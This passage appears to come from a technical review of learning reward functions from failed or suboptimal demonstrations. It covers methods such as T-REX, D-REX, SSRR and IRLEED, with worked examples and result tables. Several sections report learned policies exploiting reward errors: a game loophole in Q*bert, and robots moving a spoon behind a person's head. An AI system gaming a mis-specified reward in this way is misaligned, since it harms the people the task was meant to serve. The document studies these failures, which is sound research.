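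The observer needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the maze works, including what the keys do. It learns which gem the player wanted, but learning what the player would give up for it would require more reward terms. The model of limited planning also leaves out other causes of failure, such as the false belief in the noodle shop example.

### Completing a failed attempt

A robot that has worked out the goal can also reuse the good part of a failed attempt. Idrees and Choi (2026), in *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE*, train a simulated humanoid robot from one video of a person failing at a physical feat, such as jumping onto a box. The robot never sees anyone succeed. The method has four main steps:

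1. Reconstruct the person's movement from the video and adapt it to the robot's body.
2. Ask a vision-language model, GPT-5, what the person was trying to do. The model proposes three reward functions for that outcome and estimates when the movement stops being useful.
3. Train the robot to follow the person's movement.
4. Train it further on the outcome's reward plus a reward for following the person. Remove the second part as the robot approaches the point where the movement stops being useful.

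Idrees and Choi call the last useful moment the point of no return. During training, they vary when the robot stops receiving the person's movement, so it learns to take over from several positions. Afterwards, they measure the true point of no return by finding the latest cutoff that still gives the highest success rate.

| Task | Success with outcome reward only | Success with the person's movement added |
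|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 0% | 99.3% |
| Kick a football into a goal | 0% | 100% |
| Backflip | 0% | 41.7% |
| Jump onto a box | 0% | 75.8% |
| Handstand | 0% | 56.3% |
| Walk along a log | 0% | 100% |

The inferred reward was never enough by itself. Robots trained on it alone almost always stayed upright or otherwise survived, but they didn't find the movement the task required. A filter based on success labels would have removed all six videos, which supplied that movement.

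The handstand shows how hard it is to find the mistake by looking. The vision-language model placed the mistake at around 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the robot succeeded most often when it followed the person until about 6.7 seconds. By then the person was upside down with their weight on their hands, so the robot only had to steady itself. A movement that looks like a failure can still be useful to a robot with different strength and balance.

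For the backflip, the vision-language model identified the right feat but put too little weight on turning upside down, the part that defines it. Turning upside down contributed only 0.05 to the inferred reward, while landing, staying upright and keeping still contributed much more. When the robot stopped following the person early, it jumped backwards and landed safely without flipping.

In these experiments, the robot had human help in finding the goal. Idrees and Choi wrote the definitions of success by hand and used the success rate to choose among the three proposed rewards. They also selected videos with a useful beginning and an outcome the simulator could support. The method should work less well when the person goes wrong from the start, or when a viewer can't easily tell what the person is trying to do.

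### Which failures to avoid and which to complete

The deliberate failures in the telepresence study are best treated as examples of what to avoid. If the person explains the failure or gives it a label such as "never do this", the learner doesn't have to guess whether the attempt was sincere. Failures that a robot produces while practising are also best treated this way, because they are evidence about traps and the robot's limits but not about what a person wants.

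When someone fumbles and breaks the mug at the dishwasher door while trying to put it away, their approach shows the outcome they intended, and the breakage shows something they presumably wanted to avoid. A learner that uses only the breakage needs other demonstrations to learn where mugs go. That is why IRL from Failure requires successful runs, while Track-and-Complete can start from a single failure.

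An attempt that failed through bad luck may contain no action the robot should avoid. After an accident like the one with the cat, the goal and the route are both worth keeping. The reward function could still reasonably penalise the broken mug, but not the decision that led to it.

The learner has to assign blame differently when a failure comes from a bad plan. When the player in the maze uses the key on the wrong door, that early action both reveals a goal and is the mistake. A rule that blames the last steps would penalise the place where the player got stuck and barely penalise the decision to use the key. To find the mistake, the learner has to know what would have happened if the player had kept the key.

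Sometimes the goal is clear but isn't the one the learner is supposed to acquire, as with the empty taxis in Shenzhen. A learner that recognised those drivers' goal could keep their routes and use them to learn how to find passengers.

A recording may not contain enough information to tell these cases apart. Several misses on different sides of a target suggest a sincere attempt, but a consistent miss could result from a bias, be meant as a warning, or be an accurate attempt at something else. Grollman and Billard suggest asking an observer to grade each of the robot's new trials as "better", "worse" or "no change". The observer wouldn't need to write a reward function or explain what went wrong, and the robot could use the grades to work out which way to move from the failure.

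## Can a ranking of poor attempts teach a reward better than the demonstrator's behaviour?

An observer who can't write down a reward function or explain why an attempt failed can often say which of two attempts was better. The difference between a bad attempt and a worse one indicates which changes bring behaviour closer to the goal, and a learner can look for behaviour that takes those changes further.

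In one failed attempt to put the mug away, the robot breaks the mug on the eighth step, for a return of −28. In another, the person gives up after 15 steps with the mug intact, for a return of −15. If an observer prefers the second attempt, a learner given the penalty of 1 per step can infer that the penalty for breaking a mug is more than 7. A filter that keeps only returns of 10 or more would delete both attempts, and so this comparison. Comparing successful runs couldn't provide the same information, because none of them contains a broken mug.

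Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(return of A) ÷ (exp(return of A) + exp(return of B))

If a reward function predicts returns of 3 and 2 for two attempts, the chance that the observer prefers the first is about 73%. The chance depends only on the difference between the returns, so returns of −27 and −28 also give 73%. This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1, applied to the person judging the attempts instead of the demonstrator. There is therefore no limit on how bad the demonstrator can be, provided that the observer is a reasonable judge.

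Rankings are also less affected by luck. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, an observer will rank a win above a safe run and a safe run above a loss, whatever the odds. But the ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so we can't tell from it whether a one-in-20 chance at the prize is worth taking.

### T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, while T-REX looks for one that explains their order. It has four steps:

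1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best. Twelve runs give 66 pairs.
2. Pick two runs at random, cut a clip of the same length from each, and assume that the clip from the better run is better.
3. Train a neural network to give each state a reward. Add up the rewards in each clip and adjust the network to reduce −ln P(better clip preferred).
4. Train a policy on the learned reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

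If the network predicts 3 for the better clip and 2 for the worse one, the loss in step 3 is 0.31. If it swaps the two predictions, the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere fits the data perfectly in ordinary IRL, but here it gives even odds for every pair and a loss of 0.69.

Cutting a dozen runs into clips gives thousands of training pairs, but some of the labels will be wrong because a bad run can contain a good stretch. Brown and colleagues also started the better run's clip no earlier than the worse run's in most of the games they tested, which encourages a reward that rises as the game goes on. They hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't use them.

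For the main tests, the demonstrations came from computer policies at early stages of training, and the true scores determined the ranking. On eight Atari games, T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven and more than doubled the best score in four. In Breakout, for example, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. In Hero, a maze game, T-REX scored 0 against a best demonstration of 13,235. (These figures are for the best of three training runs.)

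Brown and colleagues also ran tests with three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. The table shows how far each one travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 runs | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 runs | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 runs | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
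| Ant, worst 40 runs | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

In the worst HalfCheetah demonstrations the robot crawled, and T-REX learned to crawl faster but not to run. When trained on the better Ant demonstrations, T-REX did much worse than the best of them, and its learned reward was only loosely related to the true one.

A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against a best demonstration of 800, although its learned reward predicted the true score poorly. The policy had found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that nobody clearly won or lost.

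### Human players and human judges

In a separate test on five Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of novice human players per game, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in three of the five.

| Game | Best human recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
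| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The last two games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. The method fails in all three games. In each, the same action can be good or bad depending on what the player has already done, which is hard to capture with a reward for single states.

Brown and colleagues then returned to the computer-generated Atari demonstrations and replaced the true rankings with human ones. They paid crowd workers to watch pairs of videos and say which showed the better performance. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. These labels agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Enduro, a racing game, had the least accurate labels, and T-REX's score there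 fell from 587 to almost zero. But Beam Rider's labels were only 63% accurate, and T-REX did as well there as it had with the true ranking, so something besides accuracy matters, presumably which pairs the workers got wrong.

In the last test, Brown and colleagues used no judgements and ranked the simulated robots' runs by when the training algorithm had produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The results were mostly comparable to those with true rankings. Someone practising with a joystick might supply a ranking in the same way, but people get tired or try something new, and most beginners improve less dependably than an algorithm training on the true reward.

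### D-REX makes its own failures

Later in 2019, Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs this policy many times, varying the share of actions it replaces with random ones. D-REX ranks the runs by noise level, on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour, and passes the ranked runs to T-REX.

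The noise helps show which features matter. If collisions become more common as the noise increases, they are probably bad. If a feature is equally common at every noise level, it probably doesn't affect the reward.

D-REX beat its best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, it raised the return from 188 to 973 using a single demonstration. On Pong, it scored −9.5, while the best demonstration scored 14. Its very high score on Q\*bert came from a known loophole in the game.

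The paper also gives a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrations on average:

shortfall of the demonstrations > feature gap + 2 × largest reward error ÷ (1 − γ)

The shortfall is how far the demonstrations' average return is below the best possible. The feature gap is the largest difference between the learned policy and the optimal one in any feature expectation. The largest reward error is the most by which the learned reward differs from the true one in any state. (The learned reward must be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1.)

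With γ = 0.9, a feature gap of 0.5 and a reward error of 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the guarantee applies if the demonstrations fall short by more than 1.5. A worse demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because there is more room for improvement, but worse data may also increase the reward error. Checking the condition requires knowing the true reward. Rankings are not part of the condition and help only by making the reward more accurate.

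Brown and colleagues show that a reward that explains perfect behaviour may give the same return to a mediocre policy and a terrible one, while a ranking forces the learner to tell them apart. Each comparison excludes some of the remaining reward functions. Seven random comparisons would be enough to exclude 99% of the possible reward functions, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real comparisons can't be chosen randomly. The counterexample from Kim and colleagues also shows that a ranking can leave a large error if the wrong pairs are missing.

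### When noise is a poor guide to quality

D-REX learns any mistake that people make consistently. In the kitchen where 70 of 100 people wrongly took the detour, a policy that copies them will usually take it too, and will take it less often when noise is added. D-REX will therefore rank the detours highest and learn that people want them. An observer who knew that the robot would fit between the chairs could correct this by ranking the direct runs first.

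Noise can also worsen behaviour too little or too much. A random action in the middle of the kitchen may make no difference, while one at the dishwasher door may break the mug. In the D-REX experiments, performance fell fairly steadily on average as noise increased, but the pattern of decline varied between tasks.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) shows that D-REX does not account for this shape. Given one run at each of three noise levels, D-REX's loss is smallest when the middle run's predicted return is exactly halfway between the other two, whether that run had 50% noise or 1%. The proof lets the three returns vary independently, but a real network computes them from states that the runs share, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

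The paper's own method, SSRR, replaces the ranking with a curve:

1. Use an existing IRL method to learn a first policy and a rough reward from the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy at many noise levels, score each run with the rough reward, and fit an S-shaped curve of score against noise.
3. Train a new reward function so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at its noise level.

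The S-shape is based on measurements from ten tasks, where S-shaped curves fitted the true fall in performance almost perfectly. The first step also adds noise during training so that the rough reward can score noisy runs. We can measure how much each change contributes by comparing the learned rewards' correlation with the true reward, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Robot | D-REX | D-REX with SSRR's noisy runs | SSRR |
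|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement came from better runs. On Ant, those runs made D-REX worse, and the curve was essential.

SSRR also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately weak demonstrations. The robot's strokes succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% under a policy from the older IRL method. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

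A year later, in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, the same researchers (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) pointed out that noise, in the form of random actions, produces a limited range of bad behaviour. When they made a policy worse in more systematic ways, they obtained rewards at least as accurate as SSRR's. Real failed attempts also add variety, because they include mistakes that random actions would almost never produce.

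### The cost of a ranking

More recent work has kept the idea behind T-REX and D-REX while trying to make the rankings easier to obtain. *TROFI* (2025) requires a ranking of only some of the runs in a dataset. It uses T-REX to learn a reward from the ranked runs, then labels every recorded state with that reward, so that a policy can train on the whole dataset without further trials. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long tasks against an opponent, where different stages can be hard to compare. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that T-REX needs too much supervision and that D-REX's assumption about noise may fail in complex tasks, so it infers each demonstrator's level of expertise from the data.

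Ranking often takes only a modest amount of work. Twelve runs require at most 66 comparisons, or about 30 if the person sorts them efficiently. An earlier method that collected comparisons throughout training used 3,400. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of runs, so ranking every pair in a dataset of 1,000 runs would take about 500,000 comparisons. Ranking a sample, as TROFI does, is more realistic for a dataset that large.

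At least some methods that learn from rankings can go well beyond the best behaviour in their data. T-REX's HalfCheetah, for example, went almost four times as far as its best demonstration. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025), which studies people whose controls prevent them from showing the best behaviour, nevertheless says that T-REX, D-REX and SSRR assume the demonstrations already contain nearly optimal behaviour. These methods are more likely to struggle when the better behaviour requires a different kind of movement, such as running when the demonstrations show only crawling.

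### Learning from two wrong answers

The most direct evidence that two failures can be worth comparing comes from language models. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of wrong answers, all of which a filter for correct answers would have discarded. Automatic judgements of which answer was less wrong were up to 20.9% better than random guessing, and training on them made the models' answers less wrong and sometimes correct.

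*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from two answers that are both worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other in some informative way. In one test, the answers in each pair differed in how many sections they had. Training on these pairs made a small Llama model write more sections, even when both answers had few. Training it to copy the better answer gave it no difference between answers to extrapolate from.

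Training pushes the model toward whatever separates the two answers in each pair, so it helps only if people care about that difference. If the preferred answers mainly have more sections, for example, the model learns to add sections, which doesn't necessarily make its answers better.

### Features that merely accompany success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied causal confusion, in which a learner relies on a feature that accompanies success in the training data but doesn't cause it. They made runs of varying quality by adding noise to good policies, then trained reward functions on 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons per task.

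| Simulated task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards accurately ranked runs like those in the data, but training a policy to maximise them produced the wrong behaviour. In the feeding task, most runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction usually brought it closer. The learned reward favoured the direction instead of the closeness, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards in the data, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

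This is a serious problem for any method that extrapolates, because going beyond the demonstrations takes the robot to states where the learned reward is untested. T-REX's running robots had an easier task. Tien and colleagues found that, with enough comparisons, the learned reward for HalfCheetah was roughly aligned with the true one, because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

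One of their tests, which resembles a return filter, simulated an observer who skipped any pair in which both runs scored below a threshold. The resulting reward was at least as accurate on new comparisons as one trained on every pair, but policies trained on it did far worse. Comparisons between two poor runs apparently helped rule out bad behaviour that the accuracy test didn't cover.

More varied failures could help. If more runs had overshot the mouth, comparing them with successful ones would have shown that closeness mattered and direction didn't. But when Tien and colleagues repeatedly added comparisons involving the robot's latest attempts, including its mistakes, the learned reward still led to poor behaviour. Removing irrelevant features from the input usually helped, but not in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was also relevant. For scratching, performance rose sharply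 when the input included a simple signal for whether the robot had scratched the itch. The lower-level data already contained this information, but the network hadn't learned to extract it.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects this to a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right during training, so a policy can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. Ranking more runs from the same levels wouldn't distinguish the two goals.

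### Failures of the reward function

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use "failure" to mean a pair of answers that the learned reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally. Their method, failure-aware IRL, does not involve failed human attempts.

The researchers wanted to work out what reward a language model was trained on. They first used a known reward to train small models to produce less toxic text. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired the original model's text with the retrained model's and assumed the second was better. They then tried to recover the reward from these pairs.

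The learned reward is the sum of two parts, one trained on all the pairs and the other only on the failures. The second part has a stricter requirement that the better answer score clearly higher. The method starts with the worst 20% of pairs and gradually reduces this share to zero. In another version, toxicity labels help identify the failures.

Patel and colleagues then retrained a model on each learned reward. About 6% of outputs were toxic with failure-aware IRL, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. On 10,000 human-written comments, the failure-aware reward correctly judged 1,001 that standard IRL got wrong, and misjudged 457 that standard IRL got right.

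Better classification didn't always mean a more accurate reward. The table compares the maximum entropy versions. AUC measures how well a reward separates better from worse answers, and the last column shows the distance from the true reward after adjusting for scale.

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
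| Failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels has the smallest distance, but in its results that version has a larger distance than standard IRL.

Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints on failures shrink the feasible reward set. Any added constraint does this, and it helps only if the true reward stays in the set. When two answers are almost equally good, requiring one to be clearly better can exclude the true reward. The researchers acknowledge that their method may mistake a small difference in quality for an error. The method also only matched standard IRL, or did slightly worse, when few pairs contrasted toxic text with non-toxic text.

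Failure-aware IRL concentrates on data that its current reward can't explain, whereas the method that Zheng and colleagues used on taxi routes learned less from such data. Concentrating on them makes sense if the reward function is wrong, and ignoring them makes sense if the data usually are. A learner can't tell which is wrong from the mismatch alone, so it needs outside evidence, which the toxicity labels provided for Failure-aware IRL.

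## Can the learner weigh demonstrations instead of dropping them?

A learner can keep a poor demonstration and count it for less. A learner that fits the Boltzmann model maximises the sum of the logarithms of the attempts' probabilities. Weighting puts a number w in front of each term:

Σ w × ln P(trajectory | reward)

The learner keeps every attempt if w = 1 for all of them. A return filter sets w to 1 for attempts that reach the threshold and 0 for the rest. Values between 0 and 1 let a twelve-step detour count less than a direct run, for example half as much.

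Weighting demonstrations by their returns still favors lucky attempts, as in the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble. Weighting each person instead removes this distortion, because their lucky and unlucky attempts then count equally.

### Confidence scores

An early approach took the weights from observers. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, point out that basketball fans can recognise good play without being able to produce it. They ask for a confidence score r, the probability that a recorded action came from an optimal policy. The action's weight is r ÷ α, where α is the share of optimal actions in the data. If α is one third, confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give weights of 2.7 and 0.3. With correct scores, the weighted data match what an optimal policy would have produced. Because each action has its own score,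 an attempt that ends in a broken mug can keep high weights for the walk across the kitchen.

Wu and colleagues needed scores for only a fifth of the data, and one of their two methods trains a classifier to predict the rest. On simulated robots, with equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two half-trained ones, both methods did far better than imitation without scores, and they tolerated random noise in the scores. But a trained classifier provided the scores in place of human observers, and random noise is a mild test because real observers may share a misconception. The experiments also measured only how well the policies performed and did not evaluate reward functions.

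### IRLEED: an error and a reliability for each person

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, dispense with the observers. Their method, IRLEED, only needs to know who recorded each demonstration. It gives person i a personal reward error, εᵢ, and a personal inverse temperature, βᵢ, and assumes that they choose as follows:

P(action in a state) ∝ exp(βᵢ × value of the action under the reward θ + εᵢ)

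Here θ is the reward that everyone shares. The error εᵢ covers whatever the person consistently overrates or underrates, and βᵢ sets how reliably they act on what they believe. The learner estimates all of these together by maximising

Σ over people, Σ over their attempts, ln P(attempt | θ, εᵢ, βᵢ)

If every εᵢ is 0 and every βᵢ is 1, this is ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner repeatedly adjusts θ in the direction

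Σ βᵢ × (person i's feature averages − the averages the model predicts for them)

so people with a higher β have more influence on the shared reward.

Suppose two people each choose 100 times between the direct route and the detour, and the direct route is worth 4 more. The careful person has a β of 0.5 and goes direct 88 times. The careless person has a β of 0.1 and goes direct 60 times. Neither has a personal error, and for now the learner knows both β's.

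If the learner starts by assuming that the routes are equally good, it predicts 50 direct runs from each person. The careful person made 38 more than predicted, and the careless person made 10 more. Multiplying these differences by each person's β gives contributions of 19 and 1 to the first adjustment. The learner keeps adjusting the reward gap until the contributions cancel, at about 4.0, the correct value.

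The careless person still influences the estimate somewhat. If they had gone direct 50 times instead of 60, the estimate would have fallen to 3.7. Ten fewer direct runs by the careful person would have lowered it to 2.6.

Modelling carelessness also works better here than giving the careless person's data less weight. A learner that uses a β of 0.5 for both people and weights them equally infers a gap of only 2.1, because it treats the careless person's near-even choices as evidence that the routes are nearly equal. Cutting that person's weight to a fifth raises the estimate to 3.2, which is still too low. With the right β for that person, the learner attributes the near-even choices to carelessness instead of a small gap.

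### What makes the estimates identifiable?

A real learner also has to estimate the β's, and from one kind of choice it can infer only the product of β and the gap. If both people want the same thing, the learner can infer that the careful one is about five times as reliable as the careless one, but not whether the gap is 4 or 8.

The second person might also be reliable but underrate the direct route. Other decisions can help distinguish these explanations. A careless person will choose almost evenly between options in every task, while someone who misjudges the space between the chairs should still choose well when loading the dishwasher.

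The personal errors create another ambiguity, because only the sum θ + εᵢ affects what person i does. The learner could set the shared reward to zero and attribute everyone's behaviour to personal errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true shared reward maximises the likelihood, but other rewards maximise it too.

Their main remedy is to penalize the squared size of the personal errors, so that the shared reward explains as much as it can. If the learner knew what reward each person was acting on, this penalty would make the shared reward the plain average of those rewards, and errors that differ from person to person would tend to cancel. The learner needs labels showing who recorded each demonstration to fit a separate error for each person.

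### How well does IRLEED work?

Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the inferred reward itself only in a simulated grid. They tested 121 combinations of personal error size and β, with five simulated people in each. They show the rewards for one example, in which the demonstrators visited one corner too often. Standard IRL gave that corner too much reward, while IRLEED removed this bias. Policies trained on IRLEED's rewards did 30.3% better on average than those trained on standard IRL's, with the largest gains when people had big personal errors and acted on them reliably.

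These tests suit the method because the simulated errors were independent and averaged zero. In the grid, the researchers also fitted the shared reward first and updated the personal terms only after it stopped changing, which probably helped in the same way as the penalty.

The other experiments measured how well the learned policies performed. In the game Lunar Lander, with simulated demonstrators who were both noisy and biased, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return. The algorithm it extends, which has no terms for individual demonstrators, reached 0.68 times that return. The two performed about equally on clean data.

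One test of IRLEED with human data combined recordings of skilled Atari players with recordings of a trained policy. Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q\*bert. The version without personal terms barely improved. The human players had scored higher than the trained policy, but their recordings were hard to learn from because they came from screenshots with different colours and timing. The result therefore provides little evidence about learning from human failures.

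In one test, dropping the weaker demonstrations worked better than weighing them, though this requires knowing which demonstrator is the expert. The researchers combined data from an expert, a partly trained policy and a barely trained one in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. IRLEED handled the mixture better than the version without personal terms, but neither did as well as when it trained on the expert alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani also give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard IRL.

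### Is the difference a mistake or a preference?

IRLEED treats anything personal as an error, but people may do a task differently because they like it that way. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, use almost the same decomposition with a different interpretation. Their method, REPRESENT, splits the reward behind each strategy into two parts:

reward for strategy i = shared task reward + αᵢ × style reward for strategy i

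where αᵢ is a fixed weight. REPRESENT first applies SSRR, the method that fits a curve of performance against added noise, to each strategy separately. It then trains all the rewards together to match those curves. One penalty keeps the style rewards small, and another term encourages each strategy's reward to distinguish its own demonstrations from those of other strategies.

Xue and colleagues did compare the learned rewards with the true ones. In Hopper, with demonstrations from two half-trained strategies, the shared reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward, against 0.58 for SSRR trained on the mixture and 0.65 for D-REX. In HalfCheetah, the correlations were 0.93, 0.82 and 0.78. SSRR did much better when it learned from one strategy at a time, so mixing strategies seems to have caused much of its shortfall.

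A high correlation with the true reward didn't guarantee the best policy. In Hopper, training on the shared reward gave a return of 1,692, above the demonstrations' average of 1,393. Training on the combined reward for the second strategy gave 2,893, although the two rewards had almost the same correlation with the true reward.

Xue and colleagues also recorded people using a keyboard to make a simulated robot arm move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The two sets of demonstrations had returns of −123 and −174, and a policy trained on the shared reward did better than both, at −106. This comparison evaluates the policy rather than the learned reward. The researchers also had to tell the learner which strategy each recording used.

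We can't tell from the likelihood whether a personal term is a mistake or a preference. A person who always holds the handle may be following a habit, or may not want to touch a hot kettle. A robot that serves only that person should keep the term if it reflects a preference and drop it if it reflects a habit, so it would have to ask which it is.

### Meeting each person's standard

Another approach avoids a common score altogether. In their work on satisficing, which treats demonstrations as acceptable rather than optimal, Shah and colleagues train a policy that each demonstrator should find at least as good as their own attempt. The designer lists costs that everyone would like to be low, such as steps taken and chairs scraped. For each demonstration and each cost, the policy has a penalty of

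max(0, a × (robot's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1)

where a sets how large a margin of improvement the robot needs.

Suppose a is 1 and the robot takes ten steps without scraping a chair. Compared with a demonstration that has twelve steps and two scrapes, both penalties are zero. Compared with one that has eight steps and one scrape, the penalty is 3 for steps and 0 for scrapes. The clumsier demonstration no longer affects training, while the faster one still trains the robot to take fewer steps. The learner therefore weights the demonstrations as it trains, and a poor one stops affecting training once the robot clearly beats it. If the robot does at least as well as the demonstrator on every cost, its behaviour is acceptable no matter how much the demonstrator cares about each one.

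The method can also compare short sections of an attempt, so a good stretch of a bad run can still count. It produces a policy but no reward function. With non-expert human players in Lunar Lander, the main version reached an average return of 193, compared with 173 for the players, −75 for behavioural cloning and −569 for T-REX. Other versions of the method averaged between 6 and −487, so the result depends on details of training. *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance* (Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by comparing whole distributions of rewards, so that a policy can support different kinds of demonstrations.

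### Weighting each moment

A long demonstration usually mixes useful work with wasted effort. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARM*, weight its parts separately. Their reward model watches video of a robot, identifies the current stage of the task and estimates overall progress from 0 to 1. A short stretch of a demonstration then has the weight

(progress gained − (μ − 2s)) ÷ 4s

limited to between 0 and 1, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the gains seen so far. If stretches gain 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01, a gain of 0.02 has a weight of 0.5 and a gain of 0.03 has a weight of 0.75. Two further rules set the weight to 0 if progress falls and to 1 if the gain exceeds a chosen level, so the method is partly a filter on moments.

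They tested it on folding T-shirts, with 200 hours of demonstrations and 12 trials per task. ReWiND is an older reward model.

| Training data | Success from a flat shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, weighted equally | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Everything, weighted using ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Everything, weighted using SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

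Weighting demonstrations with a good reward model produced better policies than keeping them all or filtering by duration. The results don't isolate the benefit of weighting, because the experiments didn't include a plain filter based on SARM's own scores. The weighting rule could also discard useful corrections, such as unfolding a sleeve to fix a bad fold, because measured progress may fall during them.

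Other recent work on policies suggests that the value of poor data depends on the data it is mixed with. The 2026 study *Learning from the Right Mistakes* tests policy gradients with importance sampling, which adjusts for the difference between the policy being trained and the one that produced the data. Low-scoring data helped in some mixtures that are common in practice, but not when the data came from a reinforcement learning agent's stored attempts, a kind of dataset that is common in research but rare elsewhere. Standard research datasets may therefore make poor demonstrations look less useful than they are.

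*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that standard offline algorithms can fail to use non-expert data when recordings are sparse, but that simple changes make the policies more robust. *Leveraging Suboptimal and Noisy Trajectories for Goal-Conditional Offline RL* reports that large amounts of noisy data improve results because they cover more of the situations a robot might face.

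### When most people share the mistake

The main weakness of estimating weights from the demonstrations is that behavior many demonstrations share can get a high weight even if it is poor. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe this problem in an earlier form of weighted cloning, which gives more weight to an action if the current policy is likely to take it. When most demonstrations are poor, the policy learns from those first, and the method then gives them even more weight.

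The kitchen example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose ten people choose repeatedly between the two routes, all with a β of 0.5. Three know that the direct route is worth 4 more. The other seven think the robot won't fit between the chairs, and act as though the detour were worth 4 more.

- A learner that treats everyone alike infers that the detour is worth 1.3 more.
- A learner that fits a separate β for each person, but no personal errors, does best by siding with the seven. If it gives them the correct β, it infers that the detour is worth 4 more. No positive β can explain why the other three prefer what it considers the worse route, so it gives them a β of 0 and ignores them.
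- A learner that knows every β and fits personal errors with IRLEED's penalty averages the ten views, and infers that the detour is worth 1.6 more. It gives the three people who were right a personal error of 5.6, and the seven who were wrong an error of only 2.4.

Weighting by reliability alone triples the mistake because it discards the people who were right. Personal errors limit the increase but don't reverse it. More recordings from the same ten people wouldn't change any of these answers.

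The satisficing method could avoid this mistake. The direct route takes fewer steps than any detour, so if only steps and breakages count against the robot, the seven people's demonstrations give it no reason to take a detour. This works because the designer has already specified that fewer steps are better, which is part of what a reward learner is supposed to find out.

The other methods also need information beyond the majority's behaviour, such as observers who know the robot fits or a few runs by someone with proven skill. It may be enough to show the seven people that the robot fits between the chairs and record them again. If they switch to the direct route, the learner can treat their earlier detours as evidence of a false belief instead of a preference.

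## Do failures improve the reward models that robots use now?

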